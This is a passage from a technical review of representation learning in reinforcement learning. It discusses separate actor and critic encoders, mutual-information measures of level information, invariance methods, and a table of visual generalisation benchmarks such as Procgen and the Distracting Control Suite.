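To estimate these quantities, Garcin and colleagues collected 65,536 steps from each trained agent, sampled 4,096 of them, and applied a nearest-neighbour method. Roughly, the estimate of I(Z; L) is high if observations with similar features tend to come from the same level. They report that the results changed little when they varied the number of neighbours or the distance measure.

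The actor's features carry almost no information about the next features, yet separate encoders improved PPO's returns on both training and test levels. A good actor therefore does not need a representation that retains everything predictable, the kind Rakelly and colleagues proved sufficient for every reward. The PPO result covers only the current task, and an actor that drops predictable information has less information to use if the task changes.

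Separate encoders have more parameters in total, but size does not explain the improvement, because PPO with separate encoders still outperformed a shared version with four times as many parameters. Separation also worked without an extra loss term, contrary to Raileanu and Fergus's warning. The newer experiments trained the separate critic nine times on each batch and the actor once, but trained the shared network three times, which may account for part of the difference. Adding advantage prediction, Raileanu and Fergus's 2021 remedy, to the actor alone made no noticeable difference to returns.

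**One small encoder cannot serve both the actor and the critic.** Garcin and colleagues illustrate the conflict with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It accepts good parts and rejects defective ones, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. To follow the best policy, the actor needs an encoder with only two outputs, "accept" and "reject". The smallest encoder that lets the critic predict the value has one output for each number of parts left to inspect, because an agent that makes no mistakes gets the same reward for every part. An actor that received only the output of the critic's encoder could not tell good parts from bad, and would do best to reject everything.

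With up to ten parts left, the actor needs two outputs, the critic needs ten, and a shared encoder must represent all 20 combinations. A large network can easily store these, but sharing the encoder gives the actor information that it does not need and that may identify the training level.

### What the measurements say about invariance methods

Garcin and colleagues also added representation losses to the actor. With MICo, PPO's actor kept 85% of the available information about the level, up from 52%, and returns generally fell. This fits the theory, since MICo arranges features by differences in value, which suits the critic better than the actor. It also agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that a metric loss adds little on other tasks.

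Data augmentation improved training and test returns for all three algorithms but changed the four measures very little. In PPO, the actor's share of information about the level rose from 52% to 54%. The improvement therefore cannot have come from making levels much harder to recognise. The encoder may still have become invariant to the particular alterations, which these measures do not isolate.

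For PPG, data variety mattered more. Training the actor's encoder to predict values helped when each batch was large and drew on many levels. Garcin and colleagues conclude that features which hold across levels help the actor, almost regardless of what they predict.

A loss on the critic can even affect what the actor's encoder contains. In the table, the actor's features contain 37% more information about future return after separation, although nothing trains them to predict it. The actor kept about 90% of this information from its observations both before and after separation, so the increase came from the observations. They became more informative because the critic's estimates influence which actions the agent learns, and so which situations it meets. Comparisons between encoders are therefore hard to interpret when each agent has collected its own data, a problem that the isolated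 encoder of Luo and colleagues avoids.

Separate encoders may be a disadvantage when a variable's relevance changes. In the uncoloured jumping task, the distance to the right-hand edge affects the value but not the best action, so the critic's encoder would keep it and the actor's could drop it. If a new rule required the agent to stop just before the edge, the policy would need this distance, but it might be only in the critic's encoder. With a shared encoder, the policy would only have to learn how to respond to it.

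### Which changes the benchmarks include

The table compares benchmarks by what differs between training and testing. The descriptions of Remastered, the Generalization Benchmark and RL-ViGen follow Luo and colleagues.

| Benchmark | New values of nuisance variables | New values of relevant variables | Change of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite with new photographs or videos | Background | None | No |
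| Distracting Control Suite | Background, camera | None | No |
| DeepMind Control Remastered | Textures, colours, lighting, camera | None | No |
| DM-Control Generalization Benchmark | Colours or videos after training on a clean background | None | No |
| RL-ViGen | Appearance, lighting, camera | Layout of the scene, the robot's body | No |
| Procgen | Visual design | Layout, starting positions | No |
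| Jumping task, plain or coloured | Floor height | Position of the obstacle | No |
| CoinRun with moved coins | Visual design | Position of the coin | No |
| Reversed controls (Benad and colleagues) | None | Physical quantities | No |

An encoder can score higher on the first four benchmarks by removing information, and it rarely scores lower for removing too much. The task is the same as in training, so the encoder fails only if it drops something that already mattered there. Procgen and the jumping task are more demanding because the agent also has to handle new layouts or positions. However, Procgen changes appearance and layout together, so a low score does not show which caused the failure.

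CoinRun comes closest to changing which features are relevant to the task, but the coin already earned the reward in training. In the coloured jumping task, colour determines the right action in both training and testing.

A zero-shot score would be a poor test of a real change in relevance, because nothing in training could have shown the agent the new rule. Measuring adaptation would be fairer. An agent could first train on red and green obstacles that it must always clear. The researchers would then change the reward for green ones, freeze the encoder and retrain only the policy. If the colours are equally common and success never rises above 50%, the features the policy uses contain no information about colour.

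Zhang, McAllister and colleagues ran half of this test in 2020 when they reused their frozen walking encoder on new tasks, but those tasks needed only variables that walking also required.
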